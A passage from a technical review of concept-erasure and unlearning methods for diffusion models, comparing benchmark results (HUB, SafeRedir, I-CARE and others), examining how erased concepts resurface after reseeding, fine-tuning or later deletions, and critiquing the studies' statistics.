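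HUB covers only seven methods, and Mansi and colleagues object that adding more requires changes to its core code. Their library, eval-unlearn, includes twelve techniques, five of which work at inference time, while HUB has only one of that kind. But the library's public leaderboard compares the twelve only on nudity.

*SafeRedir* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) compared eleven earlier methods with a new one, which detects a target during generation and shifts the prompt's embedding away from it. Most of the tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the targets were nudity, Van Gogh and churches. Four of the methods also appear in HUB. The table shows the percentage of images in which detectors still found the target.

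| Method | Van Gogh in HUB | Van Gogh in SafeRedir | Nudity in SafeRedir | Church in SafeRedir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receler | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 14.6 |
| ESD | 2.9 | 9.0 | 7.2 | 34.6 |
| MACE | 14.6 | 28.4 | 0.7 | 16.8 |
| UCE | 24.2 | 58.2 | 7.3 | 29.8 |

For Van Gogh, the four methods rank in the same order in both studies, despite different prompts and detectors. The percentages are higher in SafeRedir, partly because one of its detectors counts an image as a Van Gogh if his style is among its top ten predictions. UCE's results for nudity in SafeRedir differ greatly from its results for unsafe content in HUB, but SafeRedir's nudity prompts contain an explicit word such as "naked", and HUB's category also includes violence and disturbing images.

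Receler's damage to the rest of the scene recurs in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, who measured each altered model's image against what the original model drew when the target word was removed or replaced. The LPIPS distance was 0.44 to 0.48 for Receler and 0.15 to 0.30 for UCE. In a separate test on nudity prompts that should show a person, Receler kept the person in 61% of images, UCE in 83% and MACE in 90%.

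AdvUnlearn, which HUB doesn't include, fits the trade-off for nudity but not for Van Gogh. It removed nudity from 98% of images but caused the second-largest loss of meaning, as measured by CLIP, among the eleven earlier methods. The paper tested only eight of the eleven on Van Gogh, and AdvUnlearn had the strongest erasure and the smallest loss among them. The size of that loss is uncertain, because the paper gives it as 5.9% in one place and 16.8% in another.

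SafeRedir comes first or second in most of the paper's comparisons, but its developers, Liu and colleagues, chose the tests. They trained it on pairs of prompts in which, for example, "well-clothed" replaces "naked", and images score higher on the preservation test when they match this kind of replacement. That gives SafeRedir an advantage over methods with a different aim, such as ESD. The ranking of the older methods is more trustworthy, since Liu and colleagues had no obvious interest in which of them did best.

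### The decision to leave out ordinary objects

HUB excludes ordinary objects from its targets because Moon and colleagues consider a concept such as "car" too general for anyone to want it erased. That is reasonable for a benchmark meant to reflect real requests, though some developers might want to remove guns or cigarettes.

Objects are also useful as probes, even if nobody wants to erase them. A tiger is obviously similar to a cat, and a missing tiger is easier to recognise than a poor imitation of Pissarro's style. EraseBench found much of the damage it reports by using objects as probes. HUB includes objects among its retained concepts. Before Pikachu was erased, bananas appeared in eight out of ten images. Afterwards, they appeared in two out of ten with ESD and one out of ten with Receler, and with MACE they were the wrong colour.

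HUB can't show how well its findings about erasure apply when the target is an object. The church results in SafeRedir suggest that they may not apply well. ESD left a recognisable church in 34.6% of images, several times its rate for nudity or Van Gogh. It also did worse than UCE on churches, although it had done much better than UCE on Van Gogh.

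## When the erased concept returns: other seeds, later training and later erasures

Most of the tests so far look for the erased concept by changing the prompt, but it can also return when the prompt stays the same. In EraseBench, retain sets caused some erased concepts to return. A new seed, further training or the erasure of something else may also bring a concept back. These are ordinary events for an open model, and none requires a hostile user.

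### The same prompt with other seeds

Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, measured how much the success of an erasure depends on the seed. They tested versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which various methods had erased nudity, using 200 nudity prompts from the Six-CD benchmark. For each method, they ran every prompt once with the benchmark's fixed seed (200 images) and then with 20 random seeds (4,000 images). They counted an image as a failure if Open-NSFW2, a nudity detector, scored it above 0.5.

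The table shows failure rates in per cent. The last column gives the share of images that failed with other seeds, counting only prompts that passed with the fixed seed.

| Model | Fixed seed | 20 seeds | Other seeds, prompts that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.5 | 85.2 | 70 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 76.0 | 81.1 | 55 |
| SAFREE | 41.0 | 35.9 | 31 |
| UCE | 35.5 | 33.5 | 25 |
| EAP | 32.5 | 28.6 | 25 |
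| MACE | 30.5 | 30.9 | 22 |
| Receler | 19.5 | 17.3 | 12 |
| ESD | 14.0 | 12.8 | 7 |
| ACE | 14.0 | 12.3 | 4 |
| SalUn | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1 |

The first two columns are close, so a single seed gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate over many prompts. But one seed isn't enough to tell which prompts are safe. After ESD, 172 of the 200 prompts passed with the fixed seed, yet 7% of their images failed with other seeds. The other 28 prompts must account for the remaining failures, which means about half of their images failed. For many prompts, the outcome therefore depends on the seed.

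Even a 7% rate matters to someone who generates many images. If every passing prompt had that rate, a user who made 20 images from one of them would have a 77% chance of getting at least one with nudity. The real chance is lower, because some prompts fail much more often than others.

The paper's highest rate of return, 55% of images, comes from Forget-Me-Not, a method that weakens the model's attention to the target. Forget-Me-Not had barely erased nudity, so this result is a poor example of a seemingly erased concept returning.

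The failure rates also depend heavily on who or what judges the images. For ESD, Open-NSFW2 flagged 12.8% of the 4,000 images and NudeNet flagged 5.3%. Five human annotators, who saw 2,000 images from half of the prompts, found nudity in 24.0% of those.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose that a prompt produces the target with probability $p$ and that each image starts from an independent seed. The chance that $n$ images are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

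$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Ten clean images are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, and 100 with up to about 3%. With the four images per prompt in SEE, the limit is 53%. For large $n$ the limit is close to $3/n$, so showing that the target appears in fewer than one image in 1,000 requires almost 3,000 clean images.

These limits assume a perfect detector. If the detector misses targets as often as HUB's does for characters, the limit rises from 26% to 31% for ten images and from 3% to 3.5% for 100 images.

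When a tester pools images from several prompts, the limit applies to the average rate over those prompts. If 100 EraseBench images of one concept, ten per prompt, were all clean, the limit on the concept's average rate would be 3%, but the limit for any single prompt, based on its ten images alone, would be 26%.

### Training on the seeds that still fail

Komaei Koma and colleagues attribute the failures to poor coverage of the noise during erasure. Methods such as ESD draw their starting noise at random, as in a model's initial training. Once the erasure begins to work, only some starting points still produce the target concept, so most training steps use images that no longer contain it. Initial training is long enough to cover the noise well despite the random draws, but erasure has to be short because extra steps can damage other concepts.

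For example, if 5% of starting points still lead to the target, a method that draws one per step will reach the target in about 50 of 1,000 steps.

The team's remedy, Adaptive Noise Sampling, looks for the remaining failures. At each step it draws 20 starting points, generates an image from each with the current model, and uses a classifier to score how clearly each image shows the target. An image with score $a_i$ gets the weight

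$$w_i = \frac{a_i}{\bar{a} + \gamma}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average score of the 20 images and $\gamma$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The model then trains on the four images with the highest weights. If 5% of starting points lead to the target, a batch of 20 will contain at least one of them 64% of the time.

The team added this procedure to four existing methods. Over 20 seeds, failures fell from 510 to 201 for ESD, from 491 to 60 for ACE, from 1,142 to 638 for EAP and from 693 to 326 for Receler. These four reductions average 61.4%. The 67.2% in the paper's abstract is the average reduction in a different measure, the return of nudity among prompts that had passed with the fixed seed. The team used NudeNet to guide training and Open-NSFW2 to evaluate the results, so the gain doesn't come only from training against the detector used for evaluation.

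The results show that the procedure strengthens erasure, but they are weaker evidence for the explanation. With ESD, failures fell by 61% on the fixed seed as well as on the 20 others, so erasure improved in general and not only where coverage had been poor. A wide search for rare starting points also seems to matter less than the weighting. When the team drew only four starting points and trained on all four, ESD's failures still fell to 238, which is most of the improvement. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the weights alone can direct training toward the failures in a batch.

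The procedure also helped less on newer generators. It reduced failures over 20 seeds by 24.7% on Stable Diffusion 3 and by 29.8% on FLUX, with a different erasure method on each. On FLUX, 703 of 4,000 images still failed.

The paper's results for artistic styles need independent confirmation. With ESD, the share of other styles that a classifier recognised rose by exactly 2.51 percentage points for nine of the ten erased styles. With EAP, it rose by exactly 2.12 points for nine of the ten. Separate experiments would hardly ever agree so closely.

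### Fine-tuning on other subjects

Many users of an open model fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of images, for example to teach it a new subject. In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026), Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning undoes an erasure.

They used seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. The targets were 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds) and four kinds of unsafe content (self-harm, hate, violence and harassment). After each erasure, they fine-tuned the model on randomly chosen concepts of the same kind, leaving out the targets. After erasing the 100 celebrities, for instance, they used pictures of other celebrities. The paper calls such images unrelated, but many would count as close relatives of the target in EraseBench's terms.

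The table shows the percentage of images in which a detector found the target before and after fine-tuning on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 0.0 → 35.5 | – |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
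| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0.0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

EraseDiff showed the clearest resurgence. It had removed the three kinds of object almost completely, but after fine-tuning they appeared in nearly every image. The celebrities that ESD had erased returned almost as fully. MACE lost part of its effect on celebrities but none on objects, although the paper describes a modest return of erased concepts in all four tasks. Fine-tuning hardly affected UCE's erasures.

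Some of the high values reflect erasure that never worked, rather than resurgence. SalUn still generated the target objects in 83.1% of images before any fine-tuning. UCE's results on unsafe content were stable, but 64.9% of its images were already unsafe before fine-tuning, so the stability is little evidence that the erasure lasted. HUB found much the same weakness in UCE. The Iron Man scores are all multiples of about 3.3 points, which suggests only around 30 images per score, so the difference between 10.0% and 13.3% may be a single image.

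The fine-tuning pictures left out the erased celebrities, so the model can't have learned their faces from those pictures and must have kept that information through the erasure. The argument is weaker for erased objects such as cars, which may appear in the background of photos of something else.

The erased concept can return even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. In one example, Suriyakumar and colleagues used MACE to erase five kinds of object, including cars, and then fine-tuned the model on other objects. When prompted for an airplane, the model generated a car. Erased concepts appeared unprompted in at least one of the object tasks with ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD, but not with SalUn, SHS or EraseDiff. A company that fine-tunes a supposedly safe model could therefore release an unsafe one without knowing it. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether that company or the original developer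 would be responsible.

### What makes resurgence stronger

Erasing more concepts at once made resurgence much stronger with ESD but made no clear difference with the other six methods. Fine-tuning for only 20 steps on a set of 250 images brought back some of the ten celebrities that MACE had erased.

The type of edit also appears to matter. Suriyakumar and colleagues saw no resurgence when they fine-tuned a UCE model through LoRA modules, and only a little when they fine-tuned all its weights. They suggest that UCE holds up well because its closed-form edit redirects the target directly. It may also help that UCE changes only the cross-attention layers.

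But the location of the edit can't be the whole reason, because ESD also changed the cross-attention layers in these experiments and the concepts it erased came back. UCE is the only purely closed-form method among the seven, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the closed-form solution from that of anything else specific to UCE.

To explain why resurgence happens, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a much simpler model, which predicts the noise in an image $x_t$ as $Wx_t$, where $W$ is a matrix. The target concept occupies certain directions, and a successful erasure makes the output of $W$ zero in all of them. They argue that if fine-tuning then changes $W$ in directions that overlap even slightly with those of the target, some of the erased concept returns. The effect is larger where the fine-tuning images vary little, because a small gradient can then cause a large change in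 the weights.

A short calculation with the same model gives a different picture. The noisy image is $x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $x_0$ is a clean image and $\epsilon$ is the noise. The gradient of the loss $\mathbb{E}\lVert Wx_t - \epsilon\rVert^2$ is

$$2W\,\mathbb{E}[x_t x_t^T] - 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,I$$

Let $P_C$ be the projection onto the target's directions. Erasure has made $P_C W$ zero, so the part of the gradient that lies in those directions is simply

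$$-2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_C$$

This expression doesn't depend on the fine-tuning images. Any further training changes $W$ in the erased directions, with or without overlap, because the added noise has a component in every direction. The change needn't bring the target back. In a direction where the fine-tuning images contain nothing, the model learns to treat all input as noise and remove it. The linear model therefore shows that fine-tuning disturbs an erasure, but it doesn't explain why an erased face returns, or why it returns after ESD and not after UCE. Suriyakumar and colleagues say it is an open question whether their analysis extends to nonlinear models.

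### Later deletions from the same model

Developers may have to erase from the same model repeatedly as removal requests arrive. *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether later deletions bring back what earlier ones removed. The deletions targeted single training images, not concepts, so the results apply only indirectly to erasing a style or character.

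The main experiment deleted up to 300 pictures, one after another, from a generator of celebrity faces. This generator takes no prompt, so the test compares each deleted picture with the model's attempt to recover it, using SSCD, a similarity score designed to detect copied images. A picture counts as forgotten if its score is below 0.7. Among pictures that the model had forgotten right after their own deletion, the final reappearance rate is the share that score 0.7 or more after the last deletion.

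After 300 deletions, this rate was 54% for EraseDiff, 52% for Prompt-Free, 50% for ReTrack, 19% for FU, 8% for SISS and 3% for LASTING, Kim and colleagues' own method. EraseDiff's rate rose quickly, from 12% after 50 deletions to 26% after 100 and 52% after 200. By then, EraseDiff had also badly damaged the generator, as its high FID shows.

A test at the end of the sequence misses pictures that return and then disappear again. In one run with SISS, 29 of 298 forgotten pictures were back at the end, and another 41 had returned earlier.

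Stronger initial forgetting did not make deletion last longer. Giving SISS more training per picture lowered the average similarity right after deletion from 0.28 to 0.07. But after 300 deletions, 31% of the pictures had returned, compared with 10% with the usual amount of training. Each figure comes from a single run, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but a very low score right after deletion evidently does not guarantee that a picture will stay forgotten.

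Kim and colleagues found a better warning sign by searching for small changes to a deleted picture's pixels that made it much easier for the model to denoise. The more these changes lowered the denoising loss, the more likely the picture was to return later. Across four methods, this measure separated pictures that returned from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so it is useful but far from reliable. LASTING applies the deletion to the altered version that is easiest to denoise instead of the picture itself, and takes nearly four times as long as SISS.

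The rates depend strongly on which pictures the team deleted. In three sets of 200, FU's final reappearance rate was 34%, 1% and 13%, so a single set is a weak basis for ranking methods. The team also deleted 30 memorised images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and between 6% and 31% of the successful deletions later failed, depending on the method. LASTING again had the lowest rate, but its percentage matches a count of 3 in 51 and ReTrack's matches 4 in 58, which is no real difference.

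A likely reason for these returns is that each deletion trains the model on the new target and on images it should retain, but does nothing to keep earlier targets deleted. If so, a later deletion affects earlier ones much as fine-tuning does. The same may happen with concepts. According to Kim and colleagues, UnlearnCanvas had already reported a rebound when styles were erased in sequence. In SEE's gradual erasure, by contrast, the steps reinforced one another because each removed another variant of the same object.

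### Whether erasure removes a concept or avoids it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways erasure might work inside a model. It might lower the likelihood of the concept itself, so that a prompt for a dog still steers the image toward a dog, but the model can no longer draw one and produces something similar. Or it might disrupt the guidance, so that the model can still draw dogs but the word "dog" no longer leads to them. Researchers also ask what erasure does inside language models.

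A test with ordinary prompts can't distinguish between the two. Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three artistic styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4. With ordinary prompts, a classifier recognised the target in at most 4.4% of images for every method.

The images that replace the target give some indication of whether an erasure disturbed the prompt's guidance or made the target unlikely. The team tracked these images as each erasure grew stronger. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to be worse at denoising pictures of the target, usually led to one consistent substitute. So did Task Vector, which first trains a copy of the model to draw the target more often and then changes the original's weights in the opposite direction. This would be expected if the guidance still worked and the target had become unlikely. Both versions of ESD produced more varied images,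 as if the prompt no longer guided the model toward anything in particular. The team warns that this test can mislead, because disturbed guidance can also produce a consistent substitute.

People who try to recover an erased concept often succeed. Recovery is easier after UCE or ESD-x than after gradient ascent, but even the more resistant methods sometimes fail.

Chatthee and colleagues also found that the methods that better resisted the erased concept's return did more damage to unrelated concepts. On images of those concepts, a classifier was right 75.0% of the time after UCE and 71.3% after ESD-x, but only 52.2% after gradient ascent and 52.8% after STEREO.

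The seed results fit both accounts. Some starting noise may lead to the target even with little help from the prompt, so a model with disturbed guidance would sometimes still generate it. Alternatively, as Komaei Koma and colleagues suggest, a method may have lowered the target's likelihood for most starting points but not all.

The fine-tuning results favour the disturbed-guidance explanation, at least for ESD. A model that generates an erased celebrity again after training on other people's faces must have kept most of its information about that celebrity. EraseDiff's results suggest the same, although Lu and colleagues did not test that method.

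In their tests, UCE left much of the target's information in the model, yet it withstood fine-tuning best. Remaining knowledge is evidently not enough for a concept to return, because later training must also restore access to it. Fine-tuning on pictures of other celebrities may do little to undo UCE's redirection. If this is right, UCE's resistance could fail when the fine-tuning captions use words whose embeddings overlap more with the erased name.

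## Every concept erased in turn: the I-CARE study

EraseBench and HUB mainly test concepts chosen for being close to the target, so they can miss harm to other concepts. The I-CARE study, released in September 2026 by Benitez Pereira and colleagues at two Madrid universities, erases each of 100 concepts from a fresh copy of the generator. It then tests all 100 concepts on every altered model to measure how much each erasure harmed each concept.

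### A formula for interference

For a target concept $e_1$ and a retained concept $e_2$, I-CARE defines interference as the average loss of quality in images of $e_2$ when $e_1$ is erased:

$$m_p(e_1, e_2) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\left[q_s(e_2, m) - q_s(e_2, u(e_1, m))\right]$$

Here $m$ is the original model, $u(e_1, m)$ is the model after method $u$ has erased $e_1$, $S$ is the set of seeds, and $q_s$ is the quality of the image generated with seed $s$. The formula works with any quality measure, but the study mainly uses the CLIP score. If images of a tiger score 31 on average before "cat" is erased and 27 afterwards, the interference is 4.

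In this formula, a positive number means damage, but the paper's tables reverse the sign. The results below follow the tables, so a negative change means damage.

The order of the two concepts matters, because erasing "cat" may harm images of tigers more than erasing "tiger" harms images of cats. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) had already found this asymmetry in a smaller matrix of concepts, which weakens I-CARE's claim to be the first benchmark of its kind. In that matrix, erasing a concept did strong damage only to related concepts and to a few that the original model drew poorly, which suffered whatever was erased.

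I-CARE uses four other measures. BRISQUE estimates the technical quality of an image without comparing it to another. The other three compare images generated before and after the erasure by their pixels (RMSE), their visual structure (SSIM) or their features in DINOv2, an image-recognition network. They register any change, even a harmless one, so they don't strictly measure a loss of quality.

### 900 altered models and 360,000 images

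I-CARE requires the concepts on a list to be of a similar kind and to have names that the model recognizes. The model must also draw them about equally well before erasure. No concept may contain another, which avoids the dispute in SEE about whether a model should still draw a pizza after "food" is erased.

The study uses three lists of 100 concepts each: people from a collection of face photographs, dog breeds, and scenes such as abbeys and ski slopes. The team balanced the people by occupation and fame, the breeds by type and grooming needs, and the scenes by whether they are natural and whether they are used for sport.

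The team tested UCE and two methods that require training. *SPARE* (Mola, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) trains a small LoRA adapter so that the target's name produces what the original model would draw for an anchor concept, and uses a retain set to preserve other concepts. *MUNBa* (Wu and Harandi, 2024) treats forgetting and preservation as two players bargaining over each weight update, which in effect gives both goals equal influence on every training step.

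The I-CARE study used three methods to erase each of 300 concepts separately, producing 900 altered models. Each model then generated images of all 100 concepts on its list with four seeds, for a total of 360,000 images. The base model was always Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the study can't show whether newer generators have the same patterns of damage.

The paper's figures for computing time are inconsistent. Benitez Pereira and colleagues estimate that erasing a concept takes about an hour, generating the images an hour and a half, and scoring them half an hour. For 900 models that would be 2,700 hours, but the paper reports about 1,200 hours of GPU time.

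A programming mistake also made two of the three lists, people and scenes, less reliable. Each image from an altered model should have had the same seed as its counterpart from the original model, but the seeds differed. The team noticed the mistake only after generating those images, and corrected it only for the dog breeds. It affects the pixel and structure comparisons most, because two images with different starting noise usually differ in layout even if the model hasn't changed.

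CLIP scores suffer less, but they still become noisier. Suppose that a scene's score typically varies by three points from one seed to the next. The difference between two separate averages of four images then has a standard error of

$$3\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{4}} \approx 2.1$$

points, so the scores for a single pair of concepts can reveal only fairly severe damage.

### Equalization and the comparison of methods

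A method that barely erases anything also does little damage, so comparing damage alone would favour weak methods. I-CARE therefore recommends equalization, which means tuning the methods until they forget their targets about equally well and then comparing the damage.

The team started with UCE, because it has the fewest settings, and tuned it by hand on five concepts from one list. They then adjusted MUNBa, and finally SPARE, to match UCE. They did this for people and scenes, but for dog breeds they instead ran each method at its own best settings, as a comparison.

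Equalization only partly succeeded. How well the methods forgot the target varied less for people and scenes than for dog breeds, but the differences were still considerable. Settings that equalize the methods on five concepts evidently don't necessarily do so on a full list of 100.

One passage in the paper describes matching the methods' CLIP changes on retained concepts as well as on the target, which would remove some of the difference that the comparison is meant to measure. The team also gave SPARE more aggressive settings because early trials suggested that it did less damage than MUNBa, so part of SPARE's damage in the results comes from those settings.

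On average, UCE lowered the CLIP scores of retained concepts least, SPARE somewhat more and MUNBa far more. MUNBa's result may not be typical of the method. Some of its models collapsed and produced only noise, for example after "Tibetan terrier" was erased, and the team did not find the cause. I-CARE's version also differs from Wu and Harandi's algorithm in that it erases concepts by subtracting LoRA adapters instead of updating the model's weights directly.

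The ranking of UCE and SPARE is no more secure, because UnlearnCanvas gives the opposite result. Mola and colleagues report that both methods removed more than 98% of the target styles in that benchmark, but that a classifier still recognised other styles in 99.5% of images after SPARE and only 60.2% after UCE. For objects, the figures were 97.9% and 39.4%. Two of the three I-CARE researchers also helped develop SPARE, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

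Different anchor concepts probably explain part of the reversal. For UnlearnCanvas, Mola and colleagues replaced each style with another style and each object with another object. In I-CARE, SPARE replaced people with a child, dog breeds with a cat and scenes with the moon. Benitez Pereira and colleagues chose these distant anchors to make any damage easier to see.

Mola and colleagues erased "gas pump" using nine different replacement concepts, or anchors, and found that the choice of anchor can matter a lot. After 500 training steps, a classifier found a gas pump in none of the images when the anchor was "truck", but in 42% of images when it was "chain saw", which looked least like a gas pump by their measure. They also expected closer anchors to protect other concepts better, but this test measured only the erasure.

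### Similarity as a predictor of damage

If similar concepts always suffered most, a developer could predict the damage from an erasure without running it. Benitez Pereira and colleagues tested four measures of similarity:

- CLIP text similarity compares the two concepts' names. Saha and colleagues also use it in SEE to judge how close a retained concept is to the target.
- DINOv2 similarity compares images of the two concepts from the original model.
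- Activation similarity compares the average outputs of the generator's cross-attention layers.
- Attribute overlap compares the labels that the two concepts share, such as a person's occupation.

The team compared each similarity measure with all five measures of interference, for every list and method. The 180 comparisons each covered the 9,900 ordered pairs of 100 concepts. No similarity measure predicted damage well across all lists and methods. Even one of the clearer relationships, between CLIP text similarity and the change in DINOv2 features for scenes under SPARE, had a correlation of only −0.28, so similarity accounted for about 8% of the variation. A regression that combined several similarity measures did no better than the best single one.

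Similarity did much better at finding the concept most at risk. When SPARE erased scenes, the concept closest to the erased one by activation similarity was among the five with the largest loss in CLIP score in 56 of 100 erasures, compared with about five expected by chance. The result was weaker for people and dog breeds, and close to chance for MUNBa. The 56 is a favourable example, because activation similarity had the strongest predictive effect of any measure in the study.

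This success rate is compatible with the weak correlations. Closest relatives make up 1% of the 9,900 pairs, so a 56% success rate gives a correlation of only about 0.24 between being the target's closest relative and being among the five most damaged concepts. A developer could reasonably check the closest relative first, but would miss much of the worst damage by stopping there. In the other 44 erasures, at least five other concepts were damaged more than the closest one.

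Two erasures show how much the pattern varies. When UCE erased "giant schnauzer", the four most damaged breeds were the four most similar to it by DINOv2. Two of them, the Russian black terrier and the bouvier des Flandres, lost more of their CLIP score than the schnauzer itself. When SPARE erased "indoor ice skating rink", the most damaged scenes included a hockey arena, a ski slope and a boxing ring, and some of the damaged scenes began to look like the moon. But a waterfall and an oil refinery, which were more similar to the rink than the boxing ring was, scored slightly better than before.

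I-CARE's design may have weakened the link between similarity and damage. Its rules favour lists of closely related concepts, because damage is more common among them. But two dog breeds are always fairly similar, and ranking such pairs by similarity is harder than separating a dog from a castle. For UCE, the team also followed the usual practice of adding close relatives of the target to the preserved set, which protects the concepts that a similarity measure would predict to be damaged. Similarity may therefore still predict damage in a more varied set, even though it did so poorly on these lists.

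Wang and colleagues had more success predicting damage from overlapping activations, but their task was easier because they predicted only which targets would cause more damage to their neighbours overall, while I-CARE also tried to predict which retained concepts would be damaged. Wang and colleagues later added five targets, from snakes to cars, and tested them with four methods. As the estimated overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.83, the average preservation of neighbours fell steadily, though only from 65.0% to 58.8%. The trend was negative for all four methods but not statistically significant for any.

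I-CARE averages each concept's activations into a single vector, while Wang and colleagues count overlapping activations. An average can't show whether two concepts overlap at the edges, so the count may predict damage better. But Wang and colleagues tested only objects, so there is no evidence yet that the count would work for people.

Benitez Pereira and colleagues also looked for indirect damage by treating their results as a network. For example, erasing the tennis player Kim Clijsters slightly affected images of the American politician John Ashcroft, and the strongest links between them ran through another tennis player, a racing driver and a singer. The team found no convincing explanation for such paths. The links probably don't describe a real chain of effects, because each comes from a separate altered model, and erasing Clijsters doesn't erase the people in between. The team presents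 I-CARE as a description of damage and makes no claim about its causes.

### The football-field experiment

In one small experiment, the team tested a possible cause, the retain set, by varying it alone. Each time, they used SPARE to erase "football field" and replace it with the moon. One retain set contained only sports scenes and another contained none. The table shows the change in CLIP score for these two sets and the default. The last row is the average for a rainforest, an ocean, an abbey, an oast house (a building for drying hops) and a pharmacy.

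| Scene | Default retain set | Sports scenes only | No sports scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football field (target) | −9.9 | −15.2 | −14.6 |
| Indoor basketball court | −12.4 | −0.1 | −15.5 |
| Outdoor basketball court | −13.0 | 0.1 | −15.9 |
| Indoor tennis court | −6.3 | −1.6 | −15.6 |
| Outdoor tennis court | −7.2 | −0.4 | −14.6 |
| Five unrelated scenes | 0.2 | −1.1 | −0.3 |

The last two columns give the clearest comparison because unlearning removed the football field about equally well in both. The four courts lost as much as the target when the retain set had no sports scenes, but less than half a point on average when it included them. The unrelated scenes lost only about a point even when the retain set contained only sports scenes, so they needed little protection.

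The default set is harder to interpret. The target, the football field, lost only 9.9 points, so the erasure was weaker than in the other two versions, yet both basketball courts lost more. I-CARE's rules require every retain set to contain all the other concepts on the list, which would include the courts. If the default set followed that rule, including the courts did little to protect them.

The paper doesn't explain the difference. Training may spend less time on each concept when the retain set is larger, but about half of the scenes on the list are sports scenes, so removing the others would only roughly double the courts' share of the training, which is a small change for such a large effect. The weaker erasure also suggests that something besides the retain set may have changed.

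The experiment also covers only one target, which the team chose because erasing it did a lot of damage, and only one method, with a deliberately distant anchor. The pharmacy's 3.3-point gain with the default set is probably noise rather than a real improvement. But noise of that size can't explain the gap between the two altered retain sets, which was at least 14 points for all four courts.

The retain set doesn't always matter this much. Mola and colleagues erased ten artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a retain set of only ordinary photographs. A classifier still recognised 92% of images in the remaining styles, compared with 98% when the retain set included some of those styles. Some erasures again caused larger losses than the average. After "crayon" was erased, the classifier recognised 76% of images in other styles when the retain set held only photographs, and 97% when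 it included other styles.

### Differences between groups

I-CARE labels every concept with attributes, so researchers can test whether erasure harms some groups more than others. The clearest pattern is that damage tends to stay within a group. Under SPARE, erasing a sports scene did the most harm to other sports scenes, and erasing a non-sports scene did the most harm to other non-sports scenes. Erasing a politician mainly damaged other politicians, and erasing an athlete mainly damaged other athletes, but artists showed no significant pattern of this kind. These results fit the football-field experiment, and shared attributes may give developers a simple way to choose a retain set when finer measures of similarity fail.

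Differences in total damage are less certain. Under UCE, erasing a sheepdog or cattle dog caused the worst damage to another breed, while erasing a spitz or a breed of a similarly old type caused the least. Under SPARE, the worst damage was greater for more famous people than for less famous ones. But that result relies on comparing visual structure, and the images of people used different seeds before and after erasure. Benitez Pereira and colleagues also note that some groups may simply appear in more varied poses.

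Isolated findings like these are hard to trust because the study runs so many tests. It derives 49 summary measures and applies them to three methods, which gives 147 tests for each attribute, or 882 for the two main attributes on each of the three lists. At the usual 5% threshold, about 44 of these would appear significant even if no attribute had any effect. I-CARE also calculates two kinds of significance test for each relationship and lets researchers choose between them, which makes chance findings more likely.

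Erasure also weakened associations between attributes, on average, with all three methods and on all three lists. The team measured these associations by comparing the DINOv2 features of images from different groups, such as men and politicians, before and after each erasure. Stereotyped associations, such as the link between men and politics, weakened most under SPARE.

This is not good evidence that erasure makes a model fairer. Benitez Pereira and colleagues attribute the change to a general loss of knowledge, which would include knowledge of stereotypes. Strong associations also have more room to fall, so they could weaken most even if the damage were not specific to stereotypes.

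### When similar concepts appear to improve

Occasionally, the concepts most similar to the target seemed to get better after it was erased. Benitez Pereira and colleagues call this "constructive interference". They found a significant link between improvement and at least one of the four similarity measures in 2.7% of erasures.

Chance could easily produce that many. With a 5% threshold, a single similarity measure would show a false link in this direction in about 2.5% of erasures, because half of the false results would be in the other direction. With four independent measures, the share would be almost 10%. The four measures aren't fully independent, so the share expected by chance probably lies between those two figures, and the observed 2.7% is near the bottom of that range.

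The strongest example came from erasing the racing driver Michael Schumacher. The five people whose CLIP scores improved most were another racing driver, Rubens Barrichello, a swimmer, an American politician, a singer and a French actress. The seeds for people also differed before and after erasure, so some of these improvements may have come from more favourable starting noise.

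## How forgetting is tested in language models

Developers also try to remove knowledge from language models, usually for privacy or copyright reasons. A typical test questions the altered model on a forget set, which covers what it should no longer know, and a retain set, which covers what it should still know. Two benchmarks from 2024, TOFU and MUSE, did much to establish this format. Their models and most of their methods are now outdated, but researchers still use their measures.

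### TOFU and its invented authors

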